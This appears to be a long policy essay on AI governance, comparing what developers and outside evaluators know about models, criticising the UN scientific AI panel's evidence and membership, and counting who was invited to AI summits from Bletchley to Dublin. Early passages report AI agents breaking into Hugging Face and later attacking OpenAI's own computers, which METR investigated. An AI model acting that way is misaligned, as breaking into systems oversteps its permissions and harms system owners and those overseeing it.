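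The collection also ends in March 2025, when companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents. Sixteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and developers and outside evaluators have since done a lot of work to understand such behaviour. The split between laboratory and real-world research may also have changed, and an agent that misbehaves while a company's own staff are using it fits neither category.

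### What outsiders have found about the models

Outsiders have demonstrated their expertise by making important findings about the abilities of new models. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking test on three OpenAI models. The target was a simulated company network that AISI had built with no deliberate way in and that security specialists had reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

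The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off, so it measured the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These conditions don't easily explain the jump from no successes to success on nearly every attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

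But OpenAI knew first. In August, about four months before the institute's result, it had warned of a potential shift in its models' hacking abilities. Its highest danger rating, "Critical", applies among other things to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that definition and decides when a model meets it. The institute contributed a test that OpenAI had not designed, and a result that a government could act on without taking the company's word. It ran the test with the safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

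Finding out how models behave inside a company is much harder for outsiders. The best example so far is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Much of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what its researchers had to get from OpenAI to write it. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left.

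Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided for free. A university department would have struggled to pay that much for a single study, even if OpenAI had given the department's researchers access.

METR's visit to OpenAI was originally planned for two days. METR's questions about how OpenAI had put the data together led to a second visit. METR then reported that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited its researchers back again and supplied a fuller set. OpenAI deserves credit for that, though less expert visitors might have accepted the first files.

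OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry. It chose the dates, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers. METR did not examine how OpenAI had run its own investigation or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

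METR's researchers disclosed that they need good relations with the companies, and that they knew a published investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The result is probably best read as independent analysis of evidence that the company supplied.

Outsiders have one advantage over any developer, which is that they can work with several rival companies. According to The Decoder, METR's study of AI agents in early 2026 documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Anthropic's engineers know their own agents' failures in detail, but they would not normally see Google's. METR now wants every company to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

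### What outsiders have found about harm in use

Outsiders often need only the developer's ordinary product to study harms that arise in use. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published by academics in 2025, reports a randomised trial of AI help with mathematics among nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Some pupils practised with a standard chatbot, some with a version that gave hints and led them through the steps, and the rest without AI.

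The United Nations panel reports that pupils with the standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the pupils had learned, those who had used the standard chatbot did worse than pupils who had never had AI, by about 17% in the published study. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. Pupils with the standard chatbot had apparently let it do the thinking, but this did not show in their practice scores.

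A developer with perfect logs would probably have missed this harm, because the logs would have shown pupils asking questions, getting correct answers and coming back for more, which looks like success. The harm appeared only when the pupils' results in an examination the developer never saw were compared with those of pupils who weren't its customers. To find it, the researchers needed schools willing to take part, a control group and a mathematics test, but not the model's training records. This is one trial in one subject, and the harm is mild compared with a wrongly refused benefit, but random assignment makes it unusually clear that the chatbot caused the harm.

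Finding other harms takes other kinds of knowledge. The panel mentions machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Any Tigrinya speaker can see that this is dangerous, but an engineer needs to know the language to see it, however well she understands the model.

The best evidence on how AI affects jobs comes from economists using employment records, and it conflicts. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, which AI companies' testing of their models would not reveal.

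The companies still hold evidence these researchers would like to have. A trial can show that a chatbot harmed the pupils who took part, but the developer's logs could show how many millions of pupils use it in the same way. Outsiders are better placed to establish that a harm exists and how it comes about, but developers can often better estimate how widespread it is.

### The evidence behind the UN panel's report

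The UN panel had to draw on all these sources for its first assessment, in July 2026, and its choices soon attracted criticism. The panel had complained that companies largely design the methods for judging their own models' safety, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concluded that without rigorous independent assessment, the public largely depends on developers' goodwill.

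A week into July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the panel of ignoring its own warning. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as scores on standard tests and the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. The researchers objected that the panel never explained how it had corrected for the source of this evidence, but they did not say it should have excluded the evidence.

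The panel's references only partly support this claim. Many of the test scores come from Epoch AI, a research group, and the doubling time comes from METR. Neither is a developer, but METR can fairly be called "developer-adjacent" because it relies on developers for access and free model use. The term fits Scale AI even better, since the company that supplied the scores for one of the hardest tests also sells data to AI developers. The panel also cites Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI directly for the danger thresholds they set themselves, which is harmless because there is no better source for what a company's policy says.

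The panel uses different sources for harms to people. For AI-generated images of child abuse, it relies on the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the UN children's agency. For discrimination it relies mostly on academics, and for employment on economists. The criticism is therefore strongest for the chapters on what models can do and weak for those on harm. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth than frontier AI and catastrophic risk. If they are right, the panel gave the most attention to the subject on which its evidence was least independent.

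The panel could hardly have avoided this entirely, since few bodies without ties to the developers can measure what the newest models do. But it could have marked whether each finding came from developers, from groups that depend on them or from neither, as medical journals do with the funding of drug trials. Tucker and colleagues propose a published method for assessing evidence, which would cost little and would let a minister in a country with no testing institute see which numbers should be checked independently.

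Such a minister would have to ask different people depending on what she wanted to know.

| Question | Who holds the evidence | What others need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What can a model do? | Developers first, then public institutes and independent evaluators with special access | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off, and money for repeated tests |
| How does it behave inside the company? | Developers, and the few outsiders they let in | Transcripts, internal records, conversations with staff and the right to publish |
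| Whom does it harm in use? | The people affected, the schools, hospitals, banks and employers that deal with them, and the academics, journalists and charities who study them; developers hold the usage logs | Control groups, public records and local knowledge, plus the logs to judge scale |
| Which risks are acceptable? | Nobody holds evidence that settles it; people who would bear the risk know what they would give up | A public decision by people whom voters can remove |

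## Who is invited to AI summits

Many of the people who could answer a minister's questions about AI risk attend AI summits. These events bring together political leaders, company executives, academics and campaigners for a day or two, and the host government decides whom to invite. Guest lists can therefore help test the complaint made at Bletchley that governments treat the companies as the experts and leave other people out.

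### The Bletchley list

The day before the Bletchley summit opened, the UK government published a list of the organisations it expected. The largest group was academia and civil society, with 46, followed by industry with 39, governments with 27 and multilateral organisations, such as the United Nations, with seven. Companies were a minority of those listed. All seven organisations that signed the critical statement at Bletchley were on the list.

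The heading "academia and civil society" is very broad, so this is weaker evidence against the charge than it looks. Seventeen of the 46 names are universities or parts of them, with three entries for Oxford and two for Stanford. The heading also includes Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company listed under industry. Another entry is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body whose chairman, Matt Clifford, was one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit. By a rough count, only about seven of the 46 work mainly on rights or the public interest, and about as many on extreme risks.

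Some of the industry classifications are also doubtful. The evaluator Apollo Research, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and the Omidyar Group, which is known for its philanthropy, could move to civil society. Cohere for AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre that trains its own language models, could move to industry. With these changes, the totals would be 47 and 38, almost the same as before.

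The gaps in the list matter more than these errors. It includes techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology companies, but no trade union and no organisation of patients, tenants or benefit claimants. Universities employ people who study these groups, but a professor who studies unfair dismissal by algorithm doesn't represent the dismissed workers.

A list of organisations also doesn't show who spoke or whom ministers listened to. A chief executive whose company supplies the government and a lecturer who says little at a roundtable each count as one entry. The list disproves the claim that the British government invited only companies, but it doesn't show whether the government treated companies as the main experts.

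### The open letter and the organisers' reply

Trade unions had already complained about their absence. Two days before the summit, Connected by Data released an open letter to Sunak. The group, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it, including union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States, Amnesty International and Privacy International.

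The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples were a worker fired by an algorithm and a loan applicant judged by postcode. They called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" and asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm.

"Selective" was a fair description. Two of the signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, had places at the summit, so the letter was partly a complaint about which parts of civil society the government had chosen. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Why work and workers deserve better* reports that some civil society guests were invited after wide concern that the list was too narrow, so protest may have widened it. Work was not on the formal agenda.

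A month earlier, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) had reported that Clifford planned for about 100 people, split roughly equally between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He kept the meeting small because Bletchley Park was a small venue and he wanted a tightly focused discussion. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he limited the company places to firms "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was meant to keep competitors out and said the aim was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

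A company may be invited to an AI summit to answer questions rather than to give advice. Without OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a summit on frontier AI would have had nobody to make promises about their models.

But the organisers did not stick to their rule. The final list includes Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the cybersecurity company Darktrace, none of them a leading developer of frontier models at the time. The government could have given one of these places to the TUC. The small venue explains why it turned most people away, but not why it chose these guests. Academics and civil society, who were supposed to fill about half the places, made up 39% of the listed organisations.

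The UK government also argued that it had listened to others before the summit. In a summary of its preparations, it counted 24 events and hundreds of participants. Its partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Participants raised bias, disinformation and job losses, and some warned that complicated rules could lead to regulatory capture by large companies. However, the government had published the summit's five objectives before it invited these contributions, so participants could add to the discussion but had little chance to change its topics.

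Six days after the summit, Clifford and a senior official, Emran Mian, answered MPs' questions in a session recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Mian said that the split between present harms and existential risk was "massively oversold", and that the civil society guests did not all belong to one camp. The guest list supports him, but his answer was about the range of opinion and did not address the unions' complaint about who was missing.

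Clifford also rejected reports that the summit had left out social harms. He told the MPs that officials had opened one roundtable with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. No trade union took part in the summit's discussion of this bias.

### Attending and shaping

The second day at Bletchley provides the clearest evidence about influence. Clifford told the MPs that it had a separate invitation list. The technology secretary chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, and Sunak chaired another for a smaller group of allied countries and nine developers. Sunak's meeting produced the agreement on testing models before release, which Clifford called a landmark.

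The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session as the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and industry leaders from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists no university, charity or union, and omits 18 of the 28 countries at the summit, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Amba Kak addressed ministers and executives that day, but neither she nor her institute is named as a participant in the testing agreement.

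Critics distinguish between attending a summit and shaping its outcome. Guests may speak, but they shape the outcome only if they influence the agenda, take part in the bargaining or help write the text that leaders approve. A government can therefore invite many civil society guests and still reach its main agreements without them.

Including the developers in that session made sense because only they could promise access to their unreleased models. Clifford gave a related reason for leaving out China, saying that its AI companies did not serve Western customers. But the agreement also covered what the tests should look for, including "significant societal harms". A union or an equality regulator could have contributed to that part without seeing a model.

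People can also shape an outcome without attending the summit. The ministers' meeting commissioned a scientific report, and the organisers asked governments to nominate experts without big commercial interests, most of them academics. Those experts probably influenced later policy more than many of the invited guests did.

### A shorter list in Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including both hosts, and three multilateral organisations. The rest are about nine academic or civil society bodies and 18 companies and related bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

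Compared with Bletchley, the number of companies and related bodies fell by just over half, while the number from academia and civil society fell by four-fifths. Companies had been slightly outnumbered at Bletchley and now outnumbered the other group two to one. Of the seven organisations that had signed the critical statement, only the Ada Lovelace Institute was still on the list, which again included no trade union.

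The count is approximate because some organisations don't fit either group. The British government listed the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that also builds models, under academia for Bletchley, but it appears among the companies for Seoul. Either label is defensible. Moving it back to academia would make the split ten to 17, with companies still well ahead.

At the Seoul summit, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to adopt safety frameworks, and governments asked them to present these at the next summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) counts these commitments among the series' main achievements. They justify many of the 18 invitations, but they are also a reason to invite more people who could judge whether the promises were any good.

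### Paris

France promised a more open process for its summit in February 2025. The government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called the event "unprecedented in its inclusiveness". More than 700 people and organisations had contributed to five working groups, and the government had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. It expected almost 100 countries and over a thousand guests from the private sector and civil society.

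These figures are less informative than the British lists because they combine companies with civil society. A thousand guests could include 500 from companies, or 900. Contributing to a working group also did not guarantee a place at the summit.

Outsiders had two other routes in. One was an open call for public-interest AI projects. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum’s Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports 770 submissions from 111 countries, 50 of them successful. The other was to organise a side event and apply to a committee for official recognition. According to the side-event charter, reproduced in the Boston Global Forum's *Paris AI Action Summit*, entry had to be free and the organisers had to pay all the costs. Free entry helped people who wanted to attend, but paying for an event was harder for a small charity than for a company.

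It is less clear who controlled the process. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steering committee as "multistakeholder", a term for processes that include companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes the committee as made up of some 30 countries and international institutions. If the ministry's description is complete, the committee was much less open than the working groups.

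Some French groups were worried before the summit began. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) complained that limited funding and opaque selection kept civil society from taking part effectively in AI governance, and asked the organisers to make the selection process public.

Konstantinos Komaitis made the sharpest criticism in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025). He wrote that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get tickets. He reported that governments did not deal directly with the other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. Only governments contributed to the final statement, yet the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada begins by listing civil society among those who had gathered in Paris.

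If Komaitis is right, the companies didn't help write the statement either. But being outside that meeting probably hurt them less, because a large company that employs thousands of people in France can arrange to see a minister the week before a summit, while a small rights group may only get that chance at the summit itself. The closed meeting also failed to produce agreement, since the United States and Britain refused to sign.

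### New Delhi

India's February 2026 summit was the most open of the four. According to Hickok and colleagues, the Indian government set up working groups and expert engagement groups in advance, and accredited events that other organisations ran before the summit. It included civil society sessions in the main programme and let in the general public. Hickok and colleagues' own side event drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

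But the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Hickok and colleagues write that the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives, all of them men. They describe a wider "participation paradox" in which civil society receives more and more invitations to speak but remains largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions.

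The ban is better evidence of campaigners' status than of lost influence, since leaders rarely negotiate during a speech. Ordinary security could explain some of the restrictions, but admitting executives and not campaigners does show whom the host wanted near the leaders on the most public day.

A better way to judge influence is to compare the declaration with what different groups wanted. More than 90 countries signed it, including China and the United States. It called for wider access to AI resources and for technology suited to local needs, and many civil society groups had supported both. But Hickok and colleagues complain that it did not address human rights or create a way to track whether countries and companies kept their voluntary promises.

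The Indian government also wanted wider access to AI, so civil society's support may have made little difference to those passages. Civil society failed on human rights and the tracking of promises, which were a harder test of its influence because they could embarrass the governments and companies at the summit. One declaration is too little evidence to prove that the Indian government ignored civil society groups, but it fits the complaint that they could speak without being able to change much.

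Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), written by a participant, is more hopeful. It agrees that many of the top sessions were "reserved for the few", but describes varied debates on language, bias, online safety and jobs. It also reports that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a security risk, but recognised its importance by New Delhi. Mozilla has long promoted open source, so it had reason to welcome this change. Still, the change suggests that arguments with little support at one summit can become central to a later one.

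### Business on stage in Dublin

The Irish government held its International AI Summit on 14 October 2026 as part of Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, outside this series. The published agenda made it possible to count speakers, which gives a better idea of who had a voice than a guest list does.

*At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reports that executives from companies or business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, or 82%. Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three other Irish ministers had seven more, and a trade unionist had the last. No civil society organisation or academic was on the agenda. The organisers expected about 1,500 invited guests but did not publish their names, so the audience may have been more varied than the speakers.

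Counting slots can still overstate a speaker's share of the time. The trade unionist, from the Communications Workers' Union, had to share ten minutes with an employers' group and was a late addition to the programme. Carolan (2026), reporting from the event in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, wrote that Irish unions had criticised the programme in July and that lawmakers later challenged the minister in charge at a committee hearing. As at Bletchley, public pressure seems to have led the host to add someone it had overlooked.

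The organisers had a reasonable case for a programme led by business. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026) presents the event as a way to make Europe more competitive, with examples of AI used in health, finance, manufacturing and farming. Companies that build and use the technology are obvious speakers for such a showcase.

The government also used the event to launch a declaration on "trusted, safe and sovereign AI", and the chair of one panel asked executives from companies including Siemens and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should have. Ireland was leading negotiations among EU governments over changes to Europe's digital laws at the time. A business audience is well placed to say what a rule would cost but is a poor source on whom it would protect.

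The choice of speakers was narrow even for a discussion of how people use AI. A panel on health, from drug discovery to patient care, consisted of speakers from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish company that uses AI to discover peptides. No health authority or patient representative took part.

Critics say the Irish government's dependence on American technology companies shaped the summit's agenda. Microsoft and Apple paid about 40% of the country's corporation tax last year, which gives the government a motive to please such companies, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the morning's keynote speech. This doesn't prove that tax determined the agenda, because a government that wanted to attract investment might have chosen similar speakers.

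People the government had left out held a two-day counter-summit, which the Communications Workers' Union helped to organise with organisations such as Oxfam and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Such events let critics set their own agenda, but ministers can easily ignore them.

European leaders also hear from people outside business. At their separate AI meeting in Dublin a month later, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an academic and one of the best-known people warning about AI, gave briefings, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. These briefings may have mattered more than a day of panels, although neither man represents workers or patients.

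### What the numbers can show

The figures from these meetings measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

| Meeting | Academia and civil society | Companies and business groups | Governments and international bodies | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 46 | 39 | 27 governments, 7 multilateral bodies | Organisations on the official list, without the British host |
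| Bletchley testing session | 0 | 9 developers | 10 countries and the EU | Participants in one agreement |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 9 | About 18 | 20 governments, 3 multilateral bodies | Organisations on the official list, including both hosts |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 together with companies | Over 1,000 together with civil society | Almost 100 countries | Expected guests, from the host's press kit |
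| New Delhi, 2026 | No comparable count | No comparable count | More than 90 countries | Countries that signed the declaration |
| Dublin, 2026 (outside the series) | 1 trade unionist | 37 | 7 politicians and commissioners | Speaking slots on the agenda |

Selective comparisons of AI summits can be used to argue either that companies have taken over or that the meetings have become more open. Bletchley, Seoul and Dublin, in that order, support the first claim, while Bletchley followed by Paris and New Delhi supports the second. Both comparisons rely on convenient choices of meetings and set figures for organisations against figures for people or speeches.

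The evidence supports a narrower criticism. Trade unions were missing from both official lists, and hosts have repeatedly kept civil society out of the most important sessions. But governments also excluded other governments from some of those sessions, and companies had a legitimate reason to attend when they were making the promises.

### Small meetings or mixed ones

Velasco and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping part of each summit small. They argue that no other international forum focuses on the most capable AI systems, and that a clear scope helps governments agree. Their example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out a defined group of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

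One proposal would divide AI summits into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI and include countries that have advanced AI or legal authority over its developers, along with the leading AI companies, possibly as observers. The second would cover AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society, with more countries and a greater range of voices.

They also warn that if the subject becomes too broad, a much larger group of technology companies may come to the summit and bring disputes about social media and other products. Widening the agenda to include everyday uses of AI therefore does not necessarily reduce the companies' share of the places. Dublin had a broad agenda about AI in ordinary industries, and business took four-fifths of the speaking slots.

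The proposal's weakness is that it would permanently separate those who attend the summits from those who shape them. Countries in the first track would choose the hosts and set the agenda for advanced AI. Companies would be in that track because they develop the technology, but the memo does not guarantee a place for independent evaluators or civil society. A group such as METR knows a great deal about frontier models without selling them, so the need for expertise doesn't justify limiting the non-government places to developers. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, though according to a note, not every author endorsed every recommendation.

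Hickok and colleagues call for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, and for a standard way to collect outside contributions and feed them into decisions. This would make it harder for a host to confine its critics to a separate event. Someone would still have to choose which critics to invite, since a host could not seat all of the more than 100 signatories who wrote to Sunak. Some governments would probably also move their real bargaining to smaller meetings.

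A summit host can give groups some influence without inviting them all. It could publish a draft of the declaration, invite comments and explain which ones it rejected. Governments would still make the decisions, but a union that asked for a rule on dismissal by algorithm could find out who turned it down and why. Most of a summit declaration is not secret, though this approach would work less well for an agreement that contained security secrets.

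### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says participants will come from governments, international organisations, universities, business and civil society. In the months before, the Road to Geneva programme will include consultations open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Organisers of preparatory events can announce them on the summit's website.

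The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council also promised, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This commitment is useful, and outsiders could check it more easily if the government published what each sponsor paid and which speaking slots that sponsor's executives received.

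The plans have broadened since the government first proposed them. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Office of Communications mentioned plans to work with partners from science and business, but not civil society. One official partner is digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digital technology and plans a major side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

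The Swiss minister Albert Rösti has since set a high standard for his own government. In July 2026 he spoke at a UN meeting in Geneva on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chairs this year. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes in AI governance. He also wanted the United Nations to set an example in its own practices, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

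Neither of the Swiss government's August announcements offers people outside government a role in drafting the summit's conclusions. Hickok and colleagues had asked in March for civil society to help set the agenda, and feared that fewer academics and campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America would come once the summit returned to Europe. Open consultations would help, especially if people could join them online. But a union in Nairobi that wants to be in Geneva when leaders settle the text will need an invitation, a visa and money for several nights in one of the world's most expensive cities.

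## How advisory bodies and drafting groups choose their members

Governments also take advice on AI from panels and drafting groups, which work for months or years, while a summit lasts a day or two. A seat on one of these groups might be more useful to the union in Nairobi than a trip to Geneva. The organizers can publish an open call and choose from the applicants, ask governments to nominate people, invite whomever they like, or admit everyone who signs up.

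Each selection method favours different people. An open call rewards those with a strong record and the time to apply. Governments tend to nominate people they trust. Officials in a hurry invite people whose names they already know, which in AI usually means chief executives and a few famous professors. Organisations with paid policy staff benefit most from open admission, even though it sounds fairest, because they have people to read the drafts and sit through the meetings.

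### The 40 members of the UN panel

The United Nations combined an open call with government nominations for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and of men and women. He had to consider governments' nominations, and could recommend no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and nobody who worked for the UN.

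More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 candidates he had put forward, about one in 65 applicants, for three years. Members speak for themselves and have promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else.

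The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN, and the Inquirer reports that the Trump administration also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. That complaint has some merit, because the UN's FAQ lists the criteria but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against nationality. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his management post at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject only him and abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

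The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each person. Sorted by main job, the 40 divide like this:

| Main affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 26 |
| Companies | 7 |
| Public research bodies | 3 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| Health non-profit | 1 |
| Biography names no current employer | 2 |

The seven members from companies work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and CoastGIS, whose chief executive is the member from Cabo Verde. Industry has 17.5% of the seats, a much smaller share than it had on the Seoul guest list. The limit of two people per affiliation stops any one company from forming a bloc, but Guterres could have chosen two people from each of ten companies.

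A person's employer is only a rough guide to their interests. The Microsoft employee runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with charities and governments, and probably has little to do with the company's frontier models. Some of the academics also have businesses. Three of their biographies mention companies they helped to found, and counting those three as industry members would raise the industry share to a quarter. Nobody on the list works for a trade union. That isn't surprising for a scientific panel, although the UN did appoint a journalist, Maria Ressa, who is now one of the panel's two chairs.

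The regional balance is also less even than it looks. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, lists members from 37 countries, including only two Americans. But at least five others, from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, work mainly at American universities or companies. Though they may well understand both places, counting members by nationality exaggerates how much the panel draws on institutions outside the countries that already lead in AI.

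### Company employees on an independent panel

Tony Oweke, who negotiated the resolution on behalf of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments argued about how independent of them the panel should be. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and some say over how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States, and Oweke doubts whether the protection will work.

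The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stricter option, a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Applying that rule to the present panel would remove the seven company employees and probably the three academics with companies. It might also exclude staff of public research bodies, such as Australia's national science agency. The panel would lose about a third of its members, including those who have most recently seen how a frontier developer works.

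Keeping company employees on the panel has advantages. An employee of Google DeepMind can tell the other members when a published result is out of date, even if she can't explain why. She can't speak for the company, and she is only one of 40 members. However, the panel works by consensus, so a small group can have more influence than its share of the seats suggests. Ressa told governments in June 2026 that any member could challenge the wording of a draft or register that they could not support it. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", which made the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This doesn't show that a company employee ever weakened a sentence, but the employees' small share of the seats doesn't rule it out.

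The European Union chose the members of the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act differently. The panel can warn regulators about dangerous models and advises them on which models should face the strictest duties. The European Commission (2025) recruited its members through an open call. Under the rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), members should be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The AI Act also requires each member to make a public declaration of interests.

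The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thinks even this may not be enough. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so conflicts of interest will be impossible to manage once people with such ties are on the panel. It also argues for strictness on the practical ground that a company could go to court to overturn a decision based on a biased expert's advice. The UN panel has less need to worry about lawsuits because it only writes reports, but it does need governments to believe them.

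### Declarations and donors

An early draft of the UN resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and to keep those disclosures up to date, but it doesn't require the UN to publish them. For funding, however, the resolution encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

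At the June briefing, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions. Ressa answered that the UN had chosen the members for balance, and that they served as individuals, drafted collectively and would keep listening to every region. These are reasons to trust the group as a whole, but they don't specify what a member with a conflict must do.

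Such a rule would matter because members had some choice over what they worked on. Yoshua Bengio, the other chair, told the same meeting that members had ranked seven working groups and picked those where they felt most useful. Volunteers from each group then formed a smaller team that made urgent editorial decisions. Any member could attend any meeting, which is a real safeguard. But someone employed by a developer could still have helped write about developers' models, and readers of the report can't tell who drafted which chapter.

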